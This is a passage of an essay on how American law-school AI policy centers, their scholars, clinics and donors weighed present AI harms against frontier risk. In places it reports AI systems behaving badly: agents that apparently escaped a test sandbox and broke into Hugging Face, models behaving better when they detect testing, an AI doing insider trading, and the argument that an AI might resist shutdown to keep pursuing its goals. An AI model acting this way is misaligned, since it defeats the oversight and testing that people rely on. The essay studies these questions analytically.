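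*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a dangerous AI could have rights and still be shut down, because the law regularly balances rights against each other and takes them away through due process. Courts already let health inspectors destroy spoiled food before the hearing takes place. This is a good answer to critics who worry that an AI with rights could go to court to stop people from switching it off, but it leaves a strategic problem. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI fights because it expects humans to shut it down, so an off-switch is compatible with peace only if an AI that behaves well can expect people not to use it.

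### Law as a guide for training AI

Most AI companies write the rules that they train their models to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024, after Google's image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, many people concluded that the company was building its employees' politics into its products. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that democratic law is a more legitimate source of rules, because legislators make it in public and voters can change it. The 17 co-authors include O'Keefe, Jonathan Zittrain and the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman.

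One proposal is to use the content of the law as a standard for how AI should behave. An AI agent building a website, for example, would check the license on a photograph before copying it, even if copyright law places no duty on the agent. Recent laws in California and New York move in this direction. The risks they address include a frontier model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

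AI systems could also use lawyers' methods. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to find out who runs an anonymous account. The instruction does not make clear whether the chatbot should help. A judge would look at how similar cases were decided and ask what the rule was meant to achieve, and Kolt and colleagues would train the chatbot to do the same.

Finally, designers could model an AI system's behavior on legal relationships. An AI assistant that manages someone's money would stay within the authority she gave it, avoid conflicts of interest, and ask her when her instructions were unclear. Balkin wanted companies to owe their users duties like these. Under this approach, the software would also have to behave as if it owed them, and the company would remain liable if it didn't.

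Kolt and colleagues reply to the vagueness objection that any rules written in ordinary language are vague, including the ones companies use now. The law at least has precedents, principles of interpretation and courts to settle disagreements. That advantage is real but limited, since Michigan's justices had the same legal methods in Bauserman's case and still disagreed. A company could choose whichever method of interpretation gave it the answers it wanted, so someone outside the company would need to see and question that choice.

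Unjust laws pose a dilemma. Kolt and colleagues say that an AI system must not help carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights law as a guide. In less extreme cases, an AI that decides for itself which laws to obey is much less predictable, and its judgment will partly reflect the company that trained it. Kolt and colleagues do not claim to have solved this dilemma, and they describe legal compliance as a minimum that other safety measures should build on.

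Human laws also assume human limits. Legislators set speed limits knowing that people will sometimes break them, and few would want a driverless car to keep to the limit with a dying passenger inside. But something harmless when one person does it may cause serious damage when millions of AI agents do it at once. Following existing law would not prevent that, so legislators would need to write new rules.

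There is still little evidence about how well any of this works. Kolt and colleagues found that existing tests of legal compliance mostly cover narrow areas, such as European data protection law. They also cite research in which an AI system carried out insider trading. Telling an agent to obey the law sometimes helps, but AI systems can often detect when researchers are testing them and may behave better as a result.

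### When AI helps to make the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026), forthcoming in the journal that published Scherer's article, considers what would happen if AI agents became better than humans at most mental work. Kolt imagines a founder who staffs a startup with AI agents. One collects data from websites and may break their terms of use. Another negotiates a license and might seek to sue if the other side broke the deal. The agents already act as if they were subject to the law and use it for their own tasks, although no court recognizes them as persons.

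AI has also begun to help make law. A city government in Brazil used it to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges have used it to research and write opinions. This creates a problem for every proposal to control AI by making it follow the law, because the AI might have helped write that law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a company document and not a law, but it shows how easily this can happen, since its listed authors include several Claude models as well as five employees. Kolt noted in early 2026 that obeying the law was not among the constitution's absolute rules, and suggested that companies could be required to give legal compliance more weight in such documents.

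If a legislature and a court both relied on the same model, they would share its biases, and the court would be less likely to catch the legislature's mistakes. AI might also change rules faster than people could learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet. Kolt thinks it would be harmful if AI made it possible to punish every minor offense, partly because people sometimes get a bad law changed by breaking it and then challenging it in court.

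Kolt doubts that penalties would control such systems. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. An AI with that attitude, told to make as much money as legally possible, would look for loopholes, and people might not understand the ones it found. Kolt would prefer AI that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct and respects its purpose. But researchers don't know how to build such an AI reliably, or how to distinguish it from one that only acts that way during tests. More advanced AI could help with the testing, but people would then have to trust that AI.

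These concerns make Kolt wary of Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Corporations have used their legal rights to shape the law in their favor, and AI agents that could own property and form organizations might do the same. Over time, the legal system could become too complicated for people to take part in. Kolt and colleagues suggest keeping humans in charge of important legal decisions. This would help only if those humans understood what they were approving and caught the errors, which Colorado's caseworkers did not.

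## The reasons scholars gave for setting frontier risk aside

Most of the scholars who studied benefits software and face recognition wrote little about superintelligent machines, but a few explained why in print. Some thought the danger was too remote. Others objected that the language made software sound like an independent actor and hid the companies behind it. They argued most forcefully that working on a hypothetical disaster took time away from helping people whom AI was already hurting.

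### Calo's argument in 2017

Ryan Calo, who wrote the review of robot cases and has ties to both the Stanford and Yale centers, gives the most detailed version of the argument. He worked at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society from 2008 to 2012, according to University of Washington School of Law's *Ryan Calo*, and KCRW's *Ryan Calo* lists his title there as director for privacy and robotics. He then joined the law faculty at the University of Washington.

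In 2016 Calo and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, complained in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems". Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) surveyed the whole field for lawmakers and students, and devoted about four of its 37 pages to whether AI might destroy humanity.

He doubted that anyone knew how to build a machine as intelligent as a person. A program could beat anyone at chess, but no research pointed toward reproducing the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. An Australian computer scientist had told him that robots were about as smart as insects. He also repeated the observation that the warnings came almost entirely from people who had never worked in the field, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

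Even if someone built such a machine, Calo saw no reason it would want to rule the world unless its makers had programmed it to. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, as saying that computers do not have testosterone.

Calo found it hard to believe that a machine might kill everyone by accident. In Bostrom's example, a powerful AI told to make paperclips destroys the Earth while mining for materials. Calo objected that such a machine would have to be clever enough to outwit all of humanity, yet simple enough to pursue one arbitrary goal.

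He worried more about people who might use AI to compromise nuclear security, disrupt markets or incite violence with targeted misinformation. But he thought the path from an attack like that to human extinction was narrow and "for now the stuff of graphic novels".

Calo feared that a fixation on killer machines would use up the attention needed for the problems AI was already causing with bias, privacy and safety. He regarded this as his strongest argument. He borrowed a phrase from Solon Barocas, co-author of the standard account of biased hiring software, who had warned of an "AI Policy Winter". The fear was reasonable in 2017, because lawmakers' interest in AI was new and might easily have faded. Calo had searched for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016.

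Calo did not claim that the danger was zero. He had met established computer scientists who took some version of it seriously, and he wrote that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some thought. How much thought was "a difficult question of policy", which he did not try to answer. Richard Posner had tried in 2004, by multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. Since Calo accepted that a small risk of a huge loss matters, his disagreement with people like Posner was about how many resources to devote to it.

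### Which premises events have overtaken

Of these reasons, the claim that nobody could see a path to general machine intelligence has held up worst. A single model can now draft a contract, write software and attack a computer network, so asking whether it can do everything a mouse can do is no longer very useful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks.

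The argument about motives is harder to judge. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A system will achieve any goal better if it stays switched on and acquires more resources, so it might resist its operators even though nobody programmed it to. The July breach does not settle the matter. In *Etzioni on AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) reports that he and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who warns of catastrophe, disagreed over whether it was rogue AI or human error. But an agent could break out of a sandbox just because that helped with its task. LeCun's point that machines lack testosterone is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in 2017.

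Calo's objection to the paperclip story still holds for a machine that isn't intelligent enough to work out what its owners meant. It is weaker if the machine can interpret their instructions correctly but was trained to pursue something slightly different. The drone that learned to fly out of its circle was far from intelligent, but greater intelligence would not have changed what its training had rewarded.

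Calo's list of possible attacks left out biology and chemistry. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system for finding medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Someone would have to turn those molecules into weapons, and human extinction would still be a long way off. But extinction is the wrong threshold for policy, because governments would have ample reason to act early against an engineered disease that might kill a few million people. Calo's argument about the narrow path does not address that case.

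### What Calo has written since

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and others, including many people building AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo replied in *Undark* magazine that he knew and respected many of the signers and thought most were sincere, but he considered the risk low. He saw no obvious path from a program that predicts the next word to one that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it".

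He suggested that the industry might welcome talk of extinction risk because discussing a distant threat costs a company much less than fixing biased products or reducing its energy use, and because saying a technology could end the world markets it as very powerful. He expected efforts to "mitigate" the risk to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

The point about incentives is fair, but it is little evidence for or against the warning. It also fits poorly with the 2017 essay, which discounted the warnings because they came from outsiders. Some scientists have neither problem. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to criticize the technology freely, and in 2017 Calo himself had named Stuart Russell of Berkeley as one of the few AI experts who shared Musk's concern. The forecast about workshops has proved only partly right, since California and New York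 have passed binding laws on frontier models.

Calo's own work kept to systems already in use. In testimony to a Senate committee in July 2024, he asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law, according to Stanford CIS's *Ryan Calo*. But his recent proposals would suit a scholar of frontier risk. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview about his book *Law and Technology*, he called for reviving technology assessment, in which experts study an invention's likely effects early. Congress had an office for this from the 1970s until the 1990s.

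Calo told Hendrix that lawmakers tend to fixate on whatever version of a technology companies have shown them. Nevada wrote a pioneering law on driverless cars with Google's prototype in mind, and applied it to any computer doing what a driver would do. Luxury carmakers then realized that the law covered self-parking and adaptive cruise control, and within a year the state had to repeal it and start again. Calo meant this as advice about method, but it is also a reason to criticize a field that studies only the AI already on sale.

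Calo wants better protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. In March 2026 he told UW News that such protections, along with expertise inside government, would let people find out what could go wrong without watching the harm unfold for years. Outside researchers discovered that Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road, and people who test frontier models worry that the models also behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

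Three years before the July breach, Calo had seen no obvious path to that kind of event. When a reporter asked him after the breach who was legally responsible, he thought criminal charges were unlikely to succeed, because prosecutors would have to show that a company had been at least reckless. But proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026).

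### Georgetown's privacy center drops the term "AI"

Emily Tucker, the executive director of Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology, objected to the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". In March 2022, she announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* that the center would stop using them in its work (Tucker, 2022).

Tucker started from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person. Turing predicted that within about 50 years computers would often fool the questioner. He also predicted that people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2022 Tucker saw no sign that the first prediction was close to coming true, though chatbots have since passed tests of that kind. She thought the second had already come true, more because of marketing than science. Companies had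 applied enormous processing power to enormous collections of personal data and sold the result as intelligence.

Tucker cited interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a research group on public communication, in which people compared predictive algorithms to divination. They knew an algorithm needed good data but did not seem to realize that somebody had built it. She concluded that the public did not know what AI was and assumed it was smarter than they were. This assumption suited companies and governments that wanted people to defer to their systems. She agreed that people might lose control over their lives, but she expected them to lose it to corporations and governments, without any superintelligence.

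The center adopted four rules for its writing:

1. Describe the technology and how it works as specifically as possible. Instead of writing that face recognition "uses artificial intelligence", the center might write that companies use huge data sets to train algorithms to match pictures of faces.
2. Point out where corporate or government secrecy prevents people from understanding a product.
3. Name the company. States do not "use AI" to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. They hire a firm called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software.
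4. Attribute actions to the people who build and use a technology, never to the technology. The center would consider writing "machine training" instead of "machine learning".

The first three rules would improve most writing about AI, and they would have helped in Michigan, where officials could blame "the system" for accusing thousands of people of fraud. The fourth, which resembles Balkin's warning about imagining a little person inside the machine, works well for a benefits formula because somebody chose each rule in the formula.

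The fourth rule works less well for the July breach. A writer who followed it could say that OpenAI ran a test in which its software broke into Hugging Face, which keeps the responsible company in view. But engineers who want to prevent the next breach need to know which steps the agents took and which of them nobody had asked for. Those steps are hard to describe without making the software the subject of a verb, so here the fourth rule conflicts with the first. Swoboda and colleagues see a similar weakness in the argument that human failings would be the real cause of AI disasters. If every technological harm counts as a human failing when traced back far enough, the claim is true but gives no guidance about what to fix.

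Tucker described the change as a discipline for the center's own staff and said it was not an attempt to create taboos. According to Georgetown Law, the center also hosts the early work of the Library of Babel Group, many of whose members signed an open letter from educators who refuse to adopt generative AI.

### Testing the distraction argument on the public

Calo's point about opportunity cost spread beyond law schools. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether talk about a future doomsday displaces talk about present risks.

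For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

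As expected, the doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right about the public, the headlines should also have lowered concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how ratings of those harms changed compared with the control group.

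| Question about present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. It is the one result that supports the distraction argument, and it deserves some weight. But the drop was less than 5% of the scale, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment, which was designed partly to check the earlier ones.

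Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that a few alarming stories do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it is not evidence of what years of such stories would do. Another limitation is that the main results are ratings, which let people rate every risk highly without choosing between them.

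### Legislators and funders

Calo was mainly concerned about policymakers' attention and research money, which are limited in a way that ratings are not. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point in November 2026 when she told KIRO 7 that regulators needed to pay attention to "the real harms", including those to workers, education and health care (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). Hoes and Gilardi did not study regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts their finding about individuals but treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators as open questions.

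Even when time for hearings is limited, concern about frontier risk does not necessarily crowd out work on present harms. The effect depends on how much that concern increases the total number of hearings. Suppose a committee holds two hearings a year on AI, both about hiring and policing. After a frontier model breaks into a company, the committee holds eight, five of them about frontier models. The share of hearings about present harms falls from 100% to 38%, but their number rises from two to three.

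Swoboda and colleagues tried to test the institutional version by breaking it into parts. They reconstructed it as the claim that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, and that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

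They found most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives are prominent in many policy debates, and those in industries such as tobacco usually played down risks. Among politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not cover smaller models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers.

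The team conceded that some trade-offs are real. Money spent removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and called for a six-month pause in 2023, so readers may want to check the examples themselves. The examples are also few, and they can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

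Later events mostly support the team's conclusion. In the fall of 2025, California enacted a law on frontier models within days of its new rules on automated hiring taking effect. The legislature wrote the law and a civil rights agency wrote the hiring rules, so the two projects were not competing for the same staff. The largest recent setback for people harmed by biased software was the federal retreat from the legal theory of disparate impact. In an April 2025 order, President Trump attacked that theory as a threat to equal treatment and merit, a rationale that did not depend on concern about superintelligence.

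## Legal doctrine, clients and money as explanations

Calo and Tucker gave reasons for setting frontier risk aside, but other factors may also explain the centers' focus on deployed systems. Lawyers learn to look for an injured person, clinics need clients, and research centers depend on donors. Any of these could have produced that focus even if the centers' scholars had taken superintelligence seriously.

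### TransUnion v. Ramirez and the rule of standing

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies. The report included a warning that his name matched one on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, so it wrongly matched thousands of law-abiding people to names on the list.

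Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of these people could not seek damages in federal court. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. For the other 6,332, there was no proof that the alert had left the company's files. The majority compared those alerts to an insulting letter written and left in a desk drawer.

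The rule behind the decision is called standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent. She must also show that the defendant probably caused it and that a court could probably remedy it. Congress cannot waive these requirements. In the majority's example, a factory in Maine breaks an environmental law. A neighbor whose land it pollutes can sue, but an unaffected person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress has authorized the suit. The four dissenters would have respected Congress's decision to let consumers sue over false credit files.

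Someone at imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask a court to order the defendant to stop, but she usually cannot collect damages for the risk alone. The majority reasoned that a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver would have no reason to sue if he never hit her.

Suppose an AI company trains a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and keeps it on poorly protected servers. Like the letter in the drawer, the model hasn't harmed anyone yet, so nobody can claim damages. Anyone who wanted a court to order better security would have to show that a theft was imminent, that the thief would use the model in an attack, and that the attack would probably hurt them. Congress could require companies to test their security and let any citizen sue over a missed test, but most citizens, like the person in Hawaii, would have no injury of their own to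 sue over.

Standing probably affects how law professors think as well as which cases they can bring. American law students learn largely by reading appeals court opinions, most of which begin with someone who claims to have been wronged. A professor who has taught from these opinions for years is likely to ask who the plaintiff is. This explains the attention scholars gave to people like Bauserman and Mobley.

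The Supreme Court's requirement of an injured plaintiff does not explain the rest of the centers' work. Citron wanted agencies to test software before launching it, Georgetown's privacy center took its evidence to legislators, and the Harvard researchers who opposed pretrial risk scores wrote to the Massachusetts legislature. Legislatures and agencies can act without an injured plaintiff. The Court's rule also binds only federal courts, and some state courts have looser requirements.

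### Fields of law that act before an injury

The search for a plaintiff does not seem to have kept lawyers from thinking ahead in other fields, so it is a weak explanation for how they approached AI. Since 1938 drug companies have had to show the US government that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Since 1954 companies have needed a federal license to run a nuclear power plant, a rule Congress adopted before the country had any commercial reactors. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams, before approving them. Law schools have taught and debated these systems for decades.

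Courts have allowed some suits before the feared harm has happened. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a 1992 case that made standing harder to prove, the Supreme Court said that a person living next to the site of a planned dam could sue if the agency skipped the environmental study, even though the dam might take years to build and the study might not change the decision. In 1978 the Court let people living near planned nuclear plants challenge a limit on what the industry would have to pay after an accident. They lost, but the Court decided their case before any accident had happened.

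A lawsuit over an unreleased AI model would be harder to bring than one over the dam. Congress had required a study of the dam, so the neighbor had an official decision to challenge. The dam's location also made it clear who had the most to lose. People who live beside a data center can sue over its noise or generator fumes, but the model inside may be no more dangerous to them than to people on another continent.

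The main obstacle seems to have been the lack of an agency with a review procedure, more than the rule of standing. A drug lawyer can study applications, trial results and the regulator's reasons for rejecting a drug. For most of the period when the centers were forming their views, no US agency reviewed AI models before release, so there was no similar record to study. This is only a partial explanation, because scholars can propose an agency that doesn't exist yet. Scherer did so in 2016, and in 2017 another lawyer, Andrew Tutt, proposed a regulator for algorithms modeled on the one for drugs.

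The history of drug regulation also suggests why such proposals got little attention. Congress passed the 1938 law after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 people in 1937. Nuclear licensing did not have to wait for a reactor accident, but everyone involved had seen what atomic bombs could do. Frontier AI caused no comparable disaster in the 2010s, so lawmakers who asked for evidence would have heard mostly forecasts.

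### A survey of law professors

For *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martinez and Winter (2022) surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. (Longtermism is the view that we should be especially concerned with how the far future goes.) About 74% agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 41% agreed for 1,000 years from now. These results count against the explanation that legal training makes people uninterested in the future. If it did, law professors should doubt that the law can do much for people who are not yet born.

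Drug regulators do not need to predict the future to decide whether to approve a drug. They require companies to run trials, and they refuse approval if the results are poor. This counters an objection from a reader of the article, who argued that law is "a fundamentally retrospective discipline" and that a lawyer who could judge future events would be a clairvoyant.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* also reports that 68% of the professors saw a reasonable legal basis for granting standing to people who will live within the next 100 years, and 51% for people living later. Few courts have allowed such suits, though in the 1990s the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of future generations. Harris notes in a summary of the survey that harm to future generations does not meet the usual test in the United States, which requires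 actual injury or immediate danger.

When asked about particular risks, the professors were most confident about climate change, where 84% thought the law had feasible ways to influence the long-term future. The figure was 66% for nuclear war, 65% for risks from synthetic biology, and 56% for AI, the lowest of the seven subjects. Treaties, statutes and specialized agencies already dealt with climate change and nuclear weapons, while AI had very little law of its own. The ranking therefore fits the idea that lawyers lacked tools for AI rather than interest in the future. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that many of the professors knew little about AI.

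The survey covered legal academics in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the technology centers. It also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the 56% might be quite different today. A professor can say that the law should protect future people without giving anything up, whereas writing about them takes time away from other subjects. The researchers also had an interest in the subject. The listing for a later paper, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), shows both Martínez and Winter as affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, which grew out of a student group at Harvard and now works on frontier AI. The institute's founders had studied at the same law school that housed the Cyberlaw Clinic, so there is reason to doubt that legal training was decisive.

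### Clinics and their clients

Clinics have a more practical reason to work on deployed systems, because they need clients whose problems students can handle in a semester or two. A man who has lost his unemployment benefits has a letter from the agency, a deadline, and a hearing where a student can represent him. The risk that an AI company may release a dangerous model next year doesn't bring clients to a clinic.

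But a clinic can help clients who have not been injured. Harvard's students helped Cathy O'Neil comment on a proposed federal rule, and Berkeley's drafted privacy principles for a city. They could have done the same kind of work for a nonprofit that wanted safety tests for advanced models, or advised an engineer who wanted to report a danger without breaking a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 Lawrence Lessig, who had founded Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, represented a group of current and former OpenAI employees in that position for free. Ten years earlier, few such clients existed, because few people worked at companies trying to build general AI.

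The need for clients is therefore a good explanation of what clinics did, especially before about 2020. It explains little about the work of the professors who wrote most of the influential scholarship. Citron, Balkin and Lemley did not need clients for their articles and could have written about any kind of AI. Clinic staff also sometimes worked without a client, as on Harvard's study of AI principles, which a new fund helped pay for.

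### The 2017 fund for AI ethics

In January 2017 a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab as its academic bases. Omidyar Network (2017), the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, pledged $10 million, as did LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The Knight Foundation pledged $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million each.

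The program later became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, commissioned an evaluation that came out in 2022. Etulain, Barry and Horváth put the amount raised at $26 million. Their list of donors leaves out Pallotta, which accounts for the difference, and it names Luminate, another Omidyar organization, in place of Omidyar Network. The initiative granted $23,325,884 to 39 recipients, in three ways:

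| Type of grant | Amount | Share of total | How the initiative chose recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab | $14,482,436 | 62% | They were the founding partners |
| Network grants | $8,093,448 | 35% | Through contacts of the director and the two founding partners |
| Challenge grants | $750,000 | 3% | An open competition on AI and the news |

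The Berkman Klein Center received about $8.3 million. The money supported much of Harvard's AI work from those years, including the research on explaining automated decisions, the first letter about pretrial risk scores, and the forum for state attorneys general.

Etulain and colleagues did not sort the projects by whether they dealt with present or future AI. The following count is the author's own, and it relies on short descriptions in an annex to the evaluation, which has 37 entries:

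- **Systems in use: 31.** These include work on face recognition, criminal justice software, online misinformation, and tools that journalists could use to analyze documents.
- **Future capabilities: 1.** The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $250,000, about 1% of the total, for work that included collecting experts' forecasts.
- **Hard to place: 4.** Princeton wrote fictional case studies, a Harvard program studied algorithms in war, the New America Foundation followed Chinese technology policy, and Harvard's Safra Center looked at the oversight of emerging technologies.
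- **No description: 1.** This was a $20,000 grant to a conference on robots.

Even if all four doubtful projects belonged with GovAI's, the five together would have received less than 5% of the money. The count is rough, because the two largest grants paid for dozens of activities and the annex gives only examples. Some of these activities concerned the near future, such as the Media Lab's research on the choices that driverless cars might face in a crash. A $400,000 grant to Berkeley concerned how to "align" algorithms, a word that AI safety researchers also use, but here it meant aligning them with fairness and explainability.

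The pattern is clear, but it does not show that donors chose the subject. The fund's early statements were broad enough to include future AI. Harvard Law School described the fund's mission as advancing AI for the public interest, emphasizing applied research and education. Hoffman was also one of the first backers of OpenAI, which set out in 2015 to build general AI safely, so he evidently did not object to thinking about advanced systems. But when the fund opened, he spoke about the hidden data and code behind decisions in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

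The researchers had a good deal of influence over where the money went. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab wrote the proposal and sat on the fund's governing board with the main donors. The two centers received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million in the first round of grants. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the centers would begin with the quality of media and information, criminal justice, and driverless cars. Most of the other recipients came from the existing networks of the centers and the director. Only 3% of the money went through an open competition, and its topic ruled out most work on frontier risk.

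The dates are also evidence against money as the original cause. Citron published *Technological Due Process* nine years before the fund opened, and Georgetown published its report on police face recognition one year before the opening. The donors helped an existing approach grow. Etulain and colleagues counted more than 250 publications from the initiative, and some of the people it supported later took jobs in government and at technology companies. A law student seeking a career in AI policy around 2018 would have found far more openings in algorithmic fairness than in frontier risk.

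Donors may also have affected the choice of subject by asking for results. The evaluation reports that a quarter of the recipients linked their work to specific changes in policy or company practice. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used its grant to hire a policy lawyer and said its campaign had contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance. Someone trying to prevent an AI disaster has no equivalent success to report, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence that their work prevented one. Etulain and colleagues advised future funders to set goals that are specific, measurable and time-bound, which would favor campaigns like the ACLU's. But GovAI also had a result to report, because the British government cited its work in a reply to Parliament.

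Most of these results come from the recipients' own accounts. We also cannot tell from the evaluation whether anyone asked for money to study advanced AI and was turned down. Such money was available elsewhere. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Computer scientists led most of the projects.

### Principled Artificial Intelligence

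The study of AI principles gives a good picture of what people meant by AI governance at the time. In 2019 the Cyberlaw Clinic posted a draft chart comparing statements of principles for AI and asked the public for comments. Jessica Fjeld of the clinic and four colleagues published the full study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2020. They compared 36 documents by governments, companies, advocacy groups and others from around the world, and found eight common themes:

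| Theme | Share of documents that include it |
|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% |
| Privacy | 97% |
| Accountability | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% |
| Safety and security | 81% |
| Professional responsibility | 78% |
| Human control of technology | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 69% |

The four most common themes match subjects the law school centers had worked on for years. The other themes could include frontier risk but usually had a more ordinary meaning. Safety mostly meant that a system should work as intended and resist attackers. Human control often meant that people should be able to request human review of an automated decision. About a third of the documents told developers to consider long-term effects, which Fjeld and her colleagues treated as part of professional responsibility.

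The sample included the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. They call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. A study of common themes will give little space to a concern that appears in only a few documents, however serious it is. Readers who took the eight themes as a checklist for good governance could easily have missed these risks.

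The Harvard fund supported the study, but it did not pay the governments and companies that wrote most of the 36 documents. Their agreement suggests that a focus on deployed systems was normal well beyond American law schools, which weakens any explanation based on US legal doctrine or one group of donors. But the team chose the documents for their prominence and variety rather than at random. Writers of AI principles also borrow from one another, so the 36 documents represent far fewer than 36 independent opinions.

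### Two centers at Georgetown

Georgetown has two centers that study AI policy in very different ways. The Center on Privacy & Technology, at the law school, works on police face recognition and the surveillance of immigrants. Its funders have included the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which also support civil rights groups. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 at the university's foreign service school. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided its initial funding of $55 million over five years and listed the grant under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

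CSET has studied the supply of advanced computer chips, China's AI workforce, military uses of AI, and how machine learning systems fail. Its researchers often ask what a country or a model will be able to do in a few years, which the privacy center rarely does. Each center's work matches the interests of its donors, and since both centers belong to the same university and work in the same city, the donors may explain the difference.

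But the two centers also draw on different professions. Defense and intelligence analysts routinely estimate what a rival could do before it acts, so an unreleased model is a familiar problem for them, much like a missile that another country is still testing. A civil rights lawyer is more likely to start with someone like Robert Williams, whom the police had already arrested. Much of CSET's early work on chips and China would also have made sense at a school of foreign service without a donor worried about advanced AI.

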